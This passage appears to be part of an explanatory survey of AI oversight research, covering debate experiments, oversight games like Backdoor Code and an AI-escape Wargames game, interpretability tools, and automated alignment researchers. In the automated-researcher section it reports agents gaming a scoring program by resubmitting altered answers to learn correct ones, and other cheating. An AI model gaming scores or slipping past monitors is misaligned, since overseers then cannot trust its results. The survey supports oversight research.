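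Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultation in every kind of task. Compared with answering alone, debate helped judges more when they lacked information than when they lacked ability. In three collections of questions, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see, and a separate tool confirmed that their quotations from it were genuine. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, although judges who could read the whole article did better still. In five other collections, everyone had the same information and the debaters' only advantage was their ability. Debate gave weaker judges little or no benefit in these.

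Kenton and colleagues also examined the cases in which the consultant had defended the answer it would have chosen for itself. Judges accepted its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. An example with invented acceptance rates shows the effect, assuming the stronger model is right 84% of the time, as it was in the five collections without hidden articles. A judge who accepts 90% of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, is correct about 77% of the time. A judge of debates who accepts 80% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones is correct about 75% of the time. The two judges are almost equally accurate, but the judge of debates catches half of the stronger model's errors, while the consultant's judge catches a tenth.

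This matters because people mostly use AI systems as consultants. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge of a consultation. It also reports that in experiments with human consultants, the consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

Kenton and colleagues' study had no human participants, and the models were far from superhuman. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever debater had to defend a falsehood. Encouragingly, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but only slightly.

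All the questions had definite answers, but an overseer must also decide many questions that have none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is secretly working against its developers. Most methods of this kind divide a hard question into easier ones, but some of those will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree. It is not known how much dividing the question helps in such cases.

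### Rating the overseer and the overseen

A judge's accuracy against one model does not show how accurate the judge would be against a better one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the difference in capability between overseer and system changes. The researchers had 14 language models play four games, each between an overseer, called the Guard, and an opponent trying to defeat it, called Houdini. They used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role, and compared these with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

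"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" proposes that a model's rating in a game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, rises with general ability, and levels off once the model has mastered the game. Ratings in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy roughly fitted this pattern. For four oversight games, the paper fits lines to the ratings and uses them to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds when Houdini, the system overseen, is 400 points above the Guard, its overseer, in general ability. The estimates allow for as many intermediate overseers as would help.

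| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the one impostor among six players | 13.5% | the Guard |
| Debate | decide which debater is right | 51.7% | the Guard |
| Backdoor Code | spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% | Houdini |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% | the Guard |

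Debate has by far the highest success rate, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the Guard did little better than chance at this gap. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

The general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so every figure for a gap of 400 relies on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games in early 2025, and their strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, which is much weaker than newer systems.

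In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often only because they were better at writing faults that worked. Once a fault did work, the Guard was no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it, at least for simple faults that people would often find obvious. Houdini lost whenever it failed to produce a working fault, so some of the Guards' victories over weak opponents required no detection.

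Wargames is the least realistic of the four. Another language model narrated each story and decided whether the AI had escaped, and the same fictional scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12% of the stories. Escaping in a story is much easier than escaping in reality. In all four games, Houdini was also acting on instructions, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

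Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer has an advantage at equal ability and gains more as both sides improve. Companies do not seem to have used these methods in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Reading a model from inside

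The Guards had to judge Houdini from outside, like Ashby's engineer with his sealed box. A company can record every number inside its own model, but the numbers have no labels. The AlphaZero study searched numbers like these for chess ideas. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that searched a language model for ideas it was ready to put into words.

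Gurnee and colleagues' tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how each pattern of activity inside the model affects what the model later writes, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) says this identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call these patterns together the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is the small part of mental activity that a person can report and reason with, while the rest runs automatically.

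An overseer could use such a tool to see which concepts a model is close to mentioning, without relying on the model's written output. But the lens selects activity by its connection with words, so it may miss processes that affect the model's behaviour without ever becoming reportable.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists outside Anthropic, wrote a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful criticism, but it does not replace independently repeating the experiments.

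Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer another source of evidence. But OpenAI said in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

### Overseeing automated researchers

If AI agents do research, people have to oversee work they might not have been able to do themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presented an early test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents the problem Burns and colleagues had studied, using two small models and a set of chat preferences. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000.

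The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding questions, but another worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on a full-sized commercial model, it improved the score by only half a point, which could have been chance.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They submitted their answers to a program that returned only an overall score. An agent could change a single answer, submit again, and learn from the new score which answer was correct. The score showed only how many answers were correct, but the researchers could find out how the agent had obtained it by examining what the agent had done. They could also still follow the agents' ideas, and spent far less time understanding and checking them than they would have needed to think of them.

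In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Teams of five agents looked for training methods that would reduce each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, in a small language model. A separate program scored every method on three to five public tests and rejected any that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept another test secret.

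The agents reduced all ten failures. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. The lowest figure was for sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and the highest was for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success). The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the secret test, and the methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

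For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scores, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. The scoring was also strict, since a method got zero overall if there was even one test it failed to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities.

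Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, but they may have missed other cases. The program that approved each method's code used the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

In this study, people could tell whether the trained model did better on the tests even if they could not have invented the method. They still had to decide whether the tests measured honesty or sycophancy well, and Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had good public tests.

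### When the test is too short

A good test can also become too easy. METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can complete (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, records which tasks the agent completes, and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

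METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, it had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take an expert eight hours or more. For an agent that completes nearly all the shorter tasks, the position of the curve depends on a few long ones. Suppose only four tasks were long enough to be difficult for an agent, and it completed two. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

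The task lengths are also uncertain. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might lower the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, but could not rule out a reduction as large as 60% or none at all. A measured horizon of 16 hours would then fall to about 11 hours, or possibly to as little as six and a half.

METR can therefore still show that an agent is too capable for most of the tasks, but not by how much. This is a measured case of opacity. It comes from the test rather than from METR's position as an evaluator, since adding more long tasks would remove it. But long tasks are slow to prepare. Timing one expert on a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks, and the agents may have improved again by the time the expert finishes.
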